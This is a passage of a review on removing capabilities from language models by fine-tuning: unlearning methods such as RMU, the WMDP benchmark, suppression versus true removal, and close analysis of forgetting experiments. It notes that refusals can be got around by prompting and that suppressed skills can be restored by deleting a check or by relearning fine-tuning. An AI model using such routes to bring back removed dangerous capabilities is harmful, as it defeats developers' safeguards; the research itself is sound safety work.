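# Removing capabilities from language models by fine-tuning: when the result can be trusted

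## What does it mean to remove a capability by fine-tuning?

Removing a capability from a language model means changing a trained model so that it can no longer do a certain kind of task but keeps its other abilities. Developers usually attempt this by fine-tuning, a further round of training, and researchers call the procedure machine unlearning. As Lizzo and Heck recount in *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), early work responded to privacy rules and aimed for a model that looked as if it had never seen particular records. Developers now also use these techniques to remove skills that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. They already train models to refuse requests for such help, but a clever prompt can get around a refusal. Removing the skill would prevent this, because no one can get a model to use a skill it doesn't have.

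### Training, and training in reverse

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine which function it is, and they change only when someone trains the model further. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, as it turns a text into a prediction, so they change with every input.

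Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as it falls, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss.

In pretraining, developers run this process over an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Nobody chooses the skills that result, because the model picks up whatever helps it predict. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller dataset that developers choose for a purpose, such as turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes knowledge as spread over many weights that also serve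 unrelated purposes. A skill is therefore not stored in one place where it could be deleted, so people try to train it away.

Removing a capability by fine-tuning takes three sets of examples. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), for instance, the target is the ability to write code. The forget set, used to make the model lose the skill, consists of short Python problems with solutions that the model itself wrote. The retain set, meant to preserve the model's other abilities, consists of school mathematics problems, chosen because earlier work had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. The held-out set consists of coding problems not used in the unlearning, which the experimenters use to check whether the skill is really gone.

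*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) starts from the textbook distinction between training, which lowers the error on a finite set of examples, and learning, which lowers it on the whole population those examples came from. Training usually produces learning, but sometimes the model only memorises the training examples. Removing a capability can fall short in a similar way. On some tasks, a model gets worse at every problem in the forget set but stays good at new ones, so held-out examples are needed to test whether the capability is gone.

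Skills also differ from facts in how completely a forget set can cover them. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, one can write down most of the ways of asking. Even then, it can be unclear what else the model should forget. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that has forgotten this fact should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Writing Python is one of the skills that Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, use as examples to distinguish skill unlearning from the removal of knowledge. No list of Python problems is complete, so the forget set for a skill is always a sample, and whether the skill is removed depends on how far the effect of fine-tuning extends beyond that sample.

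Dangerous knowledge falls between factual knowledge and skill, since a field like virology involves both a large body of facts and the ability to apply them. Unwanted behaviour, such as toxic language, may be another category. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that models represent dangerous knowledge and toxic language differently, so an unlearning objective that works for one may not work for the other.

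### Four ways to make a model forget

The loss defines the fine-tuning method. Fine-tuning changes the weights in some way that lowers the loss, but not necessarily in the way the developer intended.

The simplest method is random-label fine-tuning, in which the model trains on the task's own questions with answers picked at random. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, applied it to 21 multiple-choice tasks, each cut down to two options per question. They first fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on the correct answers, and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. Then they fine-tuned that version again on the same questions with coin-flip answers. Write p for the probability that the model gives to the right option. Against a fair coin, the expected loss is

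−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = ½. So the loss rewards indifference between the two options. But there is a second way to bring it down. If each question keeps the same coin-flip answer throughout the training, the model can simply memorise the list, and a memorised list has no bearing on a question outside it. The method as Zhang and colleagues ran it also has no retain set, so nothing in the loss protects the model's other abilities.

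Gradient difference goes after the correct answers directly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write its objective as

loss = −(forget loss) + (retain loss)

where both terms are ordinary cross-entropy. The minus sign turns training around on the forget set: the model gets credit for giving the correct text a low probability. On the retain set it trains as usual.

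The first term has no lower bound. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the right token approaches zero, so the optimiser can always reduce this term further by making the model worse. In an extreme case reported by Shankar and colleagues, gradient ascent, the version without a retain term, drove the perplexity of a model with 2.7 billion weights to around 10 to the power of 71. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens among which a model's prediction is split, and a good model's is small.) A retain term helps, but if the two gradients differ a lot in size, the larger one determines the direction of the update.

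Gradient difference also doesn't specify where the lost probability goes. Probabilities have to sum to one, so making one sentence less likely makes others more likely, and these may include paraphrases of the sentence the model was supposed to forget. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. For example, if the model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability near zero, it picks the wrong answer every time, which means it can still tell the two apart.

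Maximising entropy, or MaxEnt, uses a forget term that has a lower bound. The term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution is from a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely. Once the output on forget examples is flat, the term reaches zero and stops changing the model. The retain term is again cross-entropy. MaxEnt rewards an uninformative output however the model produces it. If the early layers worked out the right answer and the last layer flattened the output, the forget term would be the same as if the model had no idea of the answer. A flat output also doesn't look much like real ignorance, because a model that had never come across a subject would presumably still guess, in fluent sentences.

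Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on activations instead of outputs. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it for hazardous knowledge. They choose one layer of the model, draw a random direction u once and keep it fixed, and scale it by a constant c. For each token t, with M(t) standing for the activations at that layer, the two terms are

forget loss = ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖², averaged over hazardous text

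retain loss = ‖M_updated(t) − M_original(t)‖², averaged over ordinary text

and the total is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, with α setting the balance. When the model reads hazardous text, its activations at that layer get dragged towards a large, meaningless vector. When it reads anything ordinary, they stay where they were. In the experiments of Li, Pan and colleagues, large activations in an early layer seemed to be hard for the later layers to process, which is the whole trick. For biology the hazardous text came from research papers; the ordinary text came from Wikipedia.

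RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so anything the other layers store about the subject remains. Its inventors concede that the method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The loss also doesn't specify how the model should treat text that resembles neither the forget set nor the retain set, or partly resembles both. An undergraduate virology question, for example, is neither a weapons paper nor a typical encyclopedia article.

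All four methods compute the forget term only on the forget examples. The developer hopes the removal extends to held-out examples, but has to measure whether it does. None of the losses has a term for how easily the skill comes back.

### Three things that "removed" can mean

A developer who reports having removed a skill might be making any of these claims:

1. The model fails on the prompts that the developer tested.
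2. The model fails on any prompt, however someone words it.
3. The skill is no longer in the weights.

Each of these is stronger than the one before. If the weights don't hold the skill, the model will fail on every prompt, including the tested ones, except a prompt long enough to teach the task from scratch. But a model that fails on the tested prompts may succeed on others, and a model that fails on every prompt may still hold the skill in its weights.

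These claims also need different evidence. A set of held-out questions is enough to show that the model fails on the tested prompts. No finite test can show that it fails on every prompt, so the best available evidence is that skilled people searched hard for a prompt that works, using paraphrases, translations, jailbreaks and automated attacks, and didn't find one. Prompting isn't enough to show that the capability is gone from the weights. That requires examining the activations or running a relearning test, which measures how fast the capability returns under further training.

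Which claim a developer needs depends on what access people will have to the model. If users can only send text to a company's servers and read the reply, the company only needs the model to fail on every prompt, though protection gets harder if customers can also fine-tune the model. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, the developer needs the claim about the weights. Li, Pan and colleagues built RMU for models behind a company's interface and leave relearning in open models to future work.

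The gap between the weakest claim and the strongest is easiest to see in a method that involves no fine-tuning. Li, Sun and Weng record a model's activations while it handles examples of the target skill, and identify the region where they fall. Whenever a new query produces activations in that region, the system stops the model and returns a fixed message that the query is not valid. On most of their tasks, performance on the target skill dropped by more than 80% relative to the original model, and performance on other skills by less than 10%. Those are excellent results for a removal method, but the model's weights are unchanged. Someone with the model's files could delete the check and restore the skill immediately, so a large drop in the test score can't by itself be evidence about the weights.

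The standard names for the two outcomes are suppression, when the model no longer shows a skill that its weights still hold, and removal, when the model would have to learn the skill anew to regain it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) warn that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about how these methods can help with legal compliance. Shankar and colleagues use three categories: behavioural suppression, "representation-level attenuation" and true forgetting. The first and third correspond to suppression and removal. The second is a matter of degree. The skill's internal trace is weakened, but somebody could still partly recover it, so attenuation is limited evidence about whether any prompt will bring the skill out.

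### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Some researchers think that the vocabulary is doing real damage here. Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should keep its original, narrow meaning. Take a training set D and a precisely specified part of it, F, that the model must forget, and call the remainder R. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so training on R yields a distribution of possible models. A procedure achieves exact unlearning if the models that it produces follow the same distribution as models trained from scratch on R. It achieves approximate unlearning if

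Dist(unlearned models, models retrained on R) ≤ τ

where Dist is some stated measure of distance, over weights or over behaviour, and τ is a tolerance.

This means that a correctly unlearned model may still answer questions about F, because R might teach the same things, but it must lose any general ability that came from F. Both consequences sound odd if one is thinking about dangerous skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and must later unlearn it. If the stolen reasoning made the model better at mathematics in general than a model trained without it, the company has to remove that improvement too, not just make the model fail on those particular problems.

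The usual methods for removing capabilities don't meet this standard. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent as suppression of outputs, and RMU and the entropy objectives as obfuscation. More fundamentally, they object that "forget how to make bombs" doesn't specify any set of training data. Somebody has to make a policy decision about whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

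The obvious objection is that nobody will retrain a frontier model to check. They answer that a goal that is out of reach is still different from the convenient one, and that researchers can always name a proxy, such as a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint from before F entered the training. They are also mostly willing to accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers ("data unlearning", "behaviour unlearning"), as long as each qualifier comes with its own guarantee. So the disagreement is mainly about people describing the weak result as if it carried the strong guarantee, and less about the word itself.

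Triantafillou and colleagues have a similar worry but propose nearly the opposite names. They call the retraining standard "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample. Suppose the training data are shapes, and the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three items still recognises circles because it saw plenty of others, which is enough for untraining. Unlearning circles means matching a model that never saw any circle. Unlearning is much closer to what a developer worried about cyberattacks wants, but it requires a definable set of all the training examples that carry the behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that broad capabilities may not have one. Their example is edge detection in vision models, which could arise from almost any image. Much the same could be true of reasoning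 or programming.

Lee and colleagues define robust unlearning for a model with an unwanted capability, given some unlabelled training text, a retain set that demonstrates the wanted abilities and a forget set that demonstrates the unwanted one. Neither set has to come from the original training data. A method succeeds if the resulting model does well on the wanted abilities and still does badly on the unwanted one after somebody has tried to restore it. Lee and colleagues test this by fine-tuning the model on the forget set at several learning rates and counting the highest score from any attempt. Their gold standard for a model without the capability is still a filtered reference model, trained from the start without the target material.

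For dangerous skills, this seems like the better definition, and a result from Lee and colleagues shows why. They trained a model to copy the outputs of a filtered reference model until the two were almost indistinguishable, but it still relearned the missing skill much faster than the filtered model did. That model would pass Yoon and colleagues' approximate test if the test compared outputs, even though the skill was still latent in its weights. It might well fail if the test compared weights, but nobody knows how to run that comparison on a large model. Yoon and colleagues are right, though, that anyone who claims removal should specify which guarantee they are offering, but most of the literature on capabilities still uses "unlearning" for all of them.

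### What WMDP measures

Much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues released along with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. Of these, 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry (*ICCU*, 2026). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

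WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge by proxy. A public list of questions about how to make a weapon would itself be a hazard, so the questions cover precursors to the dangerous knowledge, closely related topics, and components of it. There is some evidence that this works. A model's accuracy on the public biology questions was close to its accuracy on 122 others that the project had withheld as too sensitive to publish, both before and after RMU. WMDP is also a decent held-out test for RMU, since the method trains on papers and code and never on the questions themselves.

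In a typical result, RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. This is good evidence that the model fails on the tested prompts, but much weaker evidence for anything else. WMDP records which of four letters the model picks when asked plainly, and Shankar and colleagues list it among the benchmarks with no adversarial component. It doesn't require a written answer, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), which uses the same multiple-choice format, cautions that its results need further validation before anyone extends them to open-ended questions. WMDP also doesn't test whether a model can combine what it knows. Li, Pan and colleagues point out that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may lack the reasoning to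 turn knowledge into a working plan.

They also write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. That inference is sensible for a model that nobody has tampered with, because ignorance is the most likely reason for a low score. It is much weaker for a model that has just been trained to do badly on this subject.

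## Does a skill lost on the training examples disappear on new ones?

A skill lost on the training examples sometimes disappears on new ones too, but this depends heavily on the task. The most direct evidence is from September 2024, when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on answers chosen by coin flip. The model's choices became close to random on the questions in the forget set, but its accuracy on new questions from the same tasks ranged from 50%, which is guessing, to 97%. Llama 2 was already more than a year old at the time and is much weaker than current models. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a recent model.

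### How the experiment worked

Zhang and colleagues report 21 tasks but name 19. These cover common sense, reading comprehension, mathematics, toxicity and a range of language skills, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, the experimenters kept the right answer and one random wrong answer. The test software computes the probability the model assigns to each option's text, averaged over its tokens, and counts the more probable option as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

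Each task had at most 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions. Some of the public datasets have the same question in both the training and test sets, so the experimenters removed those questions from the test set.

The first stage fine-tuned the model on the right answers for 100 epochs (passes through the training questions) or until it got 99% of those questions right. Accuracy on new questions rose for almost every task. So before anyone tried to remove the skill, it was about as strong as this kind of training could make it.

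In the second stage, the model trained on either the right option or the wrong one, chosen by a new coin flip in every epoch. It therefore couldn't lower the loss by memorising a fixed list of answers, only by giving both options equal probability.

That still doesn't determine what happens on a new question. The model could become indifferent across the whole task, or only on the 1,000 questions it trained on, and the loss would be the same. The narrower outcome is plausible because the first stage trained the model on exactly these questions, so it may have memorised some of the answers on top of having the general skill. Training on random labels could then remove the memorised answers and leave the skill intact. Using different questions in the two stages would test this.

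### The forget gap and the forget ratio

Zhang and colleagues score the outcome on test questions in two ways:

forget gap = accuracy after forgetting − ½

forget ratio = (fine-tuned accuracy − accuracy after forgetting) / (fine-tuned accuracy − ½)

The gap is the model's remaining accuracy above chance. The ratio is the share of above-chance accuracy that training on random labels removed, so 1 means complete forgetting and 0 means none.

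Suppose a model scores 55% after forgetting, a gap of 0.05. If its fine-tuned accuracy was 95%, the ratio is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, and nearly all of the skill is gone. If its fine-tuned accuracy was 56%, the ratio is 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17, and the model has kept most of the little skill it had.

The gap seems more relevant to deciding whether to release a model, since it measures what the model can still do. The ratio is better for judging the method, but it gets very noisy when the fine-tuned accuracy is low. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. In the 56% example, an error of that size in the final score would change the ratio from 0.17 to 0.43 or −0.10.

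Neither number accounts for how good the model was before the experiment. If a model starts at 70%, rises to 90% with fine-tuning and falls back to 70% with random labels, the ratio is 0.5. That sounds like half the skill, but the model is exactly as capable as it was at the start.

Zhang and colleagues sort their results into tasks where accuracy hardly moved from its fine-tuned level, tasks where it fell but stayed above the original level, and tasks where it fell below the original level, sometimes all the way to 50%. They find the middle group interesting because the model couldn't fully unlearn what it had just learned, so forgetting didn't simply reverse learning. But some asymmetry is to be expected, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was thirty times smaller for forgetting (0.0001) than for fine-tuning (0.003).

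### Accuracy on new questions

This is how accurate the model was on test questions after training on random labels, with up to 1,000 training questions and with 100:

| Task | What the model has to decide | 1,000 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still holds once a pronoun is replaced by a name or noun | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ARC Easy | Answers to easier school science questions | 0.86 | 0.84 |
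| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| CREAK | Whether a claim about a person or thing is true | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| ToxiGen | Whether a statement is toxic | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| SciQ | Answers to science exam questions | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| PIQA | Which way of doing an everyday physical task works | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 0.66 | 0.63 |
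| PubMedQA | Answers to questions about medical abstracts | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| MathQA | Answers to mathematics word problems | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ARC Challenge | Answers to harder school science questions | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no, given a passage | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.50 | 0.57 |
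| CB | Whether a text supports a claim embedded in it | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| COPA | Which of two events is the cause or effect | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 0.50 | 0.62 |

With 1,000 examples, eight of the 19 tasks fell to 0.50, seven stayed at 0.76 or above, and four ended up in between. The mean, about 0.65, is therefore a poor guide to any particular skill.

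Zhang and colleagues say that common-sense tasks are harder for a model to forget than tasks about grammar and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). I think the table supports this only weakly. Of the five entailment tasks, QNLI, RTE and CB fell to 0.50, but MultiNLI stayed at 0.79 and WNLI at 0.97, the highest score of all. The four tasks they class as common-sense reasoning average about 0.7, and the ten language tasks average 0.62. That difference is small compared with the range among the language tasks, from 0.50 to 0.97.

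A low score doesn't always mean the model forgot a skill, either. The MathQA score ended at 0.56, but word problems are hard for a model of this size. Without the fine-tuned accuracy, we can't tell whether the random labels removed a skill or the model never had much of one.

### Two halves of one science exam

The most instructive comparison is between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of school science questions from the same collection and in the same format. Challenge contains the questions that two simple algorithms both got wrong, one based on looking up text and the other on which words occur together. Easy contains the rest. When the model was trained on random labels for one set and then tested on new questions from that set, it scored 0.50 on Challenge and 0.86 on Easy.

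So fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove or preserve "school science" as a whole. The removal would have looked complete if a developer had picked the Challenge questions to represent the subject, and unsuccessful if they had picked the Easy ones. The developer couldn't have predicted which result to expect from the subject or the format.

Zhang and colleagues use this pair to argue that harder tasks aren't harder to forget, and here the model did forget the harder one. This may be partly because it was less accurate on Challenge questions to begin with, so its accuracy had less far to fall before reaching 50%. But that doesn't explain why accuracy on Easy questions was still 86% at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's confidence and the variety of its internal representations of a task were both weak predictors of forgetting.

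The language tasks include a similar pair, WSC and WNLI. Both derive from Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only makes sense if the reader understands the situation. WSC ended at 0.66 and WNLI at 0.97. This comparison is less clean than the one between the two halves of ARC, because WNLI has a different format that turns the problem into a question about entailment.

### Does the number of examples matter?

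Zhang and colleagues ruled out a shortage of training examples as the main explanation for the failures. When they reran the experiment with 100 examples per task instead of 1,000, the level of forgetting was similar.

The table supports a weaker claim, that broadly the same tasks resist forgetting at both training sizes. The correlation between scores at the two sizes is about 0.73, but seven of the 19 tasks moved by ten points or more. BoolQ scored 0.77 after training on 100 examples and 0.50 after 1,000, and QNLI went from 0.71 to 0.50, so both tasks would seem resistant in a test with 100 examples but forgotten in one with 1,000. In six of the seven cases, training on more examples led to more forgetting. A note beside the table is more careful than the main text. It says that some datasets show less forgetting with fewer examples, and only that size isn't the full explanation.

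MultiNLI went the other way, from 0.61 with 100 examples to 0.79 with 1,000. On a test of 1,000 questions, an 18-point difference is far too big to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. It may well be due to chance in the training, though. The table has one figure for each task and size, so we can't tell how much a second run would differ.

The comparison also changes both the number of examples and the amount of training. The model trained on three questions at a time, so 100 epochs meant about 33,000 weight updates with 1,000 examples but only 3,400 with 100 examples. The extra forgetting could come from the greater variety of questions or from the additional training.

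Some evidence comes from a different method, RMU. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, applied it to Zephyr-7B with random subsets of the usual biology texts and tested the result on WMDP. With 5% of the texts, RMU lowered the score almost as much as with all of them, but this took more than the usual single epoch of training. With 1%, it took more than 70 epochs. This suggests that, for RMU, the amount of training matters more than the number of examples.

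That may not extend to random labels. Pal and colleagues found that a small set of keywords accounts for much of the effect, and a few biology papers probably contain most of them. Questions about everyday objects, like those in PIQA, don't share a specialized vocabulary.

### Wrong answers instead of random ones

Random labels might also be a poor way to teach a model anything, since they contain no rule. So Zhang and colleagues tried flipped labels, where the model always trains on the wrong option. Here there is a rule to learn, and a model that had learned it perfectly would turn 95% accuracy into 5%. They adjusted the forget ratio to match, with

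fine-tuned accuracy − (1 − fine-tuned accuracy)

in the denominator, so that a ratio of 1 means a complete reversal.

The tasks that resisted fine-tuning on random labels also resisted fine-tuning on a consistent rule. This is stronger evidence than the random-label result alone, because fine-tuning usually teaches consistent rules well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the resistance comes from how fine-tuning interacts with the task and isn't specific to random labels. That seems right for these two methods, which are closely related.

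They also repeated the random-label experiment on GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, and GPT-2, with 124 million, and report broadly the same trends in the forget ratio. GPT-J is the more useful check because GPT-2 is so small that its fine-tuned accuracy is low, and the ratio is least reliable when accuracy is low. The similar trends help to show that the Llama 2 results weren't specific to one model, but both GPT models are older than Llama 2, so they provide no evidence about larger or more recent models.

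### When the training stopped

The forgetting stage ran for 100 epochs or until accuracy on the test questions dropped below 50%, whichever came first. This rule probably explains why eight tasks have scores of exactly 0.50 and none has 0.47 or 0.52. A score of 0.50 therefore shows that accuracy fell to about 50% at some point, but not that it would have stayed there.

Accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, and the rule ends the run at a low point. On a test of 100 questions, a model that would get 55% right in the long run has roughly a one in seven chance of scoring below 50. A run of up to 100 epochs gives many chances for such a dip, even though successive scores on the same questions aren't independent. On a test of 1,000 questions the chance is less than one in a thousand, so this is mainly a problem for small datasets like CB and COPA. Whatever the dataset's size, the test questions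 are no longer an independent test if they are used to decide when to stop. Using the validation questions for that decision would have avoided this.

This problem doesn't affect the failures to forget, because ARC Easy, WNLI and the other resistant tasks never fell below 50% at any epoch. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that forgetting can fail to spread to new questions than that it can spread completely.

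### The choice of learning rate

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough learning rate can always produce forgetting. They chose a rate that produced it gradually, over several epochs, and used it for every task. The comparison between tasks is therefore still informative, but "unforgettable" in the paper's title should be read as "unforgettable at this rate".

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much the learning rate and the number of unlearning requests matter. It used random labels to make Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, forget a collection of scientific abstracts and code. After one request at a learning rate of 0.000003, accuracy on this forget set fell from 78.9% to 77.7%. Doubling the rate brought it down to 74.3%. After 100 requests in a row at the lower rate, it was 0.4%, but the model had stopped working, with accuracy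 on the retain set down from 65.5% to 0.7%.

These scores are for the forget set itself, so they don't show whether forgetting spreads to new examples. They do suggest that raising the learning rate on WNLI or ARC Easy wouldn't help much. On the eight tasks where scores fell to 0.50, or chance, the drop could come from general damage to the model rather than the loss of one skill. In the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, training on random labels for one task often lowered accuracy on others.

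### Is 50% the right baseline?

Random guessing scores about 0.50 on a two-option test, but a model without the skill can score higher. In many of these tasks the options are always the same two words, so a model could ignore the question and always choose the more common answer. In MRPC, about two-thirds of the sentence pairs have the same meaning, so always answering "yes" would score about 0.67. The model's 0.80 is 30 points above random guessing but only about 13 points above always answering "yes".

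Imbalance can also make forgetting look more complete than it is. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes". If random labels pushed the model towards "no" on all questions, its score could fall to 50% and end the run, even if it still gave "yes" a higher probability on questions where "yes" is right than on the others. Averaging the accuracy on "yes" questions with the accuracy on "no" questions would fix the first problem. Fixing the second would require comparing the model's probabilities across questions, not just counting its choices.

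A more principled baseline would be the score of the retrained model that Yoon and colleagues use as their standard. Such a model would be hard to produce for skills like these, because almost all text involves grammar or common sense. But it would let researchers measure how a model without the skill performs instead of assuming it.

### What two-option questions can and can't detect

Choosing between two options is much easier than producing an answer, especially if the wrong option is a poor one. So a score of 0.86 on ARC Easy may overstate how useful the model would be to someone asking it about science. But an easy test is good at detecting traces of a skill, which helps a developer who wants to be sure the skill is gone.

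The bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues trained and tested in the same format. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares twelve unlearning methods, concludes that multiple-choice scores only partly show what a model has lost, and adds a test with open questions. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, one method, RT, lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on question answering but by less than 6% on multiple choice. A model that falls to 0.50 on BoolQ's two options might therefore still answer the same questions correctly in its own words.

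The test questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions, so they were about the easiest test of whether forgetting had spread to new questions, and in some cases it had not. Yoon and colleagues want harder tests, such as testing mathematical reasoning with problems of a different kind from those in the forget set. A model that can no longer answer new BoolQ questions may still be capable of other kinds of reading comprehension.

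### Evidence from other experiments

The closest independent test also used Llama 2. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, had the model forget how to sort short requests into categories of intent, for three domains in turn: work, travel and home. They scored it separately on examples used in the unlearning and on unused ones. One of the methods they tried replaces the right answers with shuffled labels or refusals and has a retain set. Its results were:

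| Accuracy | Before | After "work" | After "travel" | After "home" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples used in unlearning | about 100% | 26.3% | 59.6% | 56.2% |
| Unused examples | about 100% | 26.7% | 59.8% | 56.7% |

The loss spread to new examples almost perfectly, but it was far from complete. The model still scored well above the under 1% expected from guessing among the dataset's 150 categories. The first result also varied by around 15 points between runs. How much a model forgets is therefore a separate question from how far the forgetting spreads.

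Gao and colleagues got a different result when they tried to remove facts instead of a skill. They used SOGD, a variant of gradient difference, to target information about invented authors. After the first removal request, the model was right on 43.7% of the examples used in fine-tuning and 76.0% of the unused ones. By the third request, the gap had nearly closed, with accuracy at 17.4% and 21.7%.

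*Reveal and Release* targets programming, a skill that developers might actually want to remove, in Llama 3 8B. Its method trains a small set of add-on weights on the model's own Python solutions and then subtracts them from the model. The share of new problems that the model solved at the first attempt fell from 69.3% to 0.3%. It fell to 20.6% with RMU and did not fall (69.8%) with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

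These results for one skill in one model range from complete forgetting on new problems to none, so a list of resistant tasks compiled using random labels may not hold for other methods. However, pass rates and scores on two-option tests aren't equivalent. A program has to be right in every detail to pass, so moderate damage can bring the pass rate close to zero, whereas a two-option test detects even a slight preference for the right answer. Given a correct program and a faulty one, the same model might still choose the correct one well over half the time.

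## Do newer unlearning methods give more even results?

Methods built for unlearning also give uneven results, as random labels do. The same method can work on one model and fail on another, or remove one skill and barely affect another. Nobody seems to have run the newer methods on the 21 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, so there is no direct comparison. Much of the recent work also tests the removal of facts or passages of text instead of skills.

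### Asking for the same fact in other ways

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 15 unlearning methods on three datasets, using questions that are logically tied to the forget set but not in it. Suppose the forget set contains the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" The four kinds of related question would look something like this:

- **Rephrased:** Which novelist created *Frankenstein*?
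- **Subject-replaced:** Who wrote *The Modern Prometheus*? (This is the novel's subtitle.)
- **Reversed:** Which novel about a scientist and his creature did Mary Shelley write?
- **One-step inference:** Whom did the author of *Frankenstein* marry?

Unlearned models still gave the supposedly forgotten answers to rephrased questions, and their intermediate layers still held the target facts. In at least one of the tests, though, the models had forgotten little to begin with. An earlier version of the paper, *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), includes an experiment that asks questions about Harry Potter and scores the answers with ROUGE, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer.

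The experimenters tried several versions of gradient ascent, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO is a relative of DPO that trains the model away from the forget examples without offering a preferred answer. Afterwards, Llama 2 7B still scored 91–95% on the original questions and roughly 88–93% on the rephrased ones. The results were very even only because the methods had hardly worked on either set of questions.

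The proposed remedy, PERMU, is meant to stop the model from expressing the same fact in other words. It simulates adversarial examples during training to find the tokens connected with the fact, then lowers all their probabilities together. Wang and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% on the original questions and up to 41% on the related ones, across several datasets and models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights.

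The results above are the best cases. On the Harry Potter questions, PERMU reduced Llama 2's score to 71.9% on the original wording and 69.9% on rephrased versions, while the best competing method left it at 84.4% on the rephrased versions. PERMU is clearly better, and its effect carries over to new wordings, but a model that still scores about 70% has kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

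It isn't obvious how to apply these tests to a skill such as programming, which has no subject to replace and no relation to reverse. The nearest equivalent of a one-step question might be a task in which programming is only one part, but none of these datasets includes such a task.

### Sentences chosen to expose a failure

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, found a way to generate related test material automatically for any forget set, without writing questions by hand. It works like this:

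1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Start from a sentence in the forget set, let the model continue it, and reword the result repeatedly. The rewording favours tokens that the fine-tuned copy finds likely, and it also pushes the sentence's internal activations away from those of the forget set.
3. Keep the sentence if it is fluent, if its activations are far enough from the forget set, and if the fine-tuning in step 1 made it clearly more probable.

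The last condition ties the new sentences to the target. If training on the forget set makes a new sentence more predictable, the model has generalised from one to the other, so unlearning the forget set should affect the new sentence too.

The experiment used three models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B), three forget sets and two methods, NPO and RMU. That makes 18 unlearned models. For each one, Jia and colleagues computed seven common measures of forgetting on 100 generated sentences and on samples from the forget set. In 61.1% of the 126 comparisons, the averages differed by more than half a standard deviation. Counting their results by forget set gives a more varied picture:

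| Forget set | Comparisons with a gap that large | New sentences less forgotten | New sentences more forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fantasy novel | 38 of 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 | 15 | 2 |
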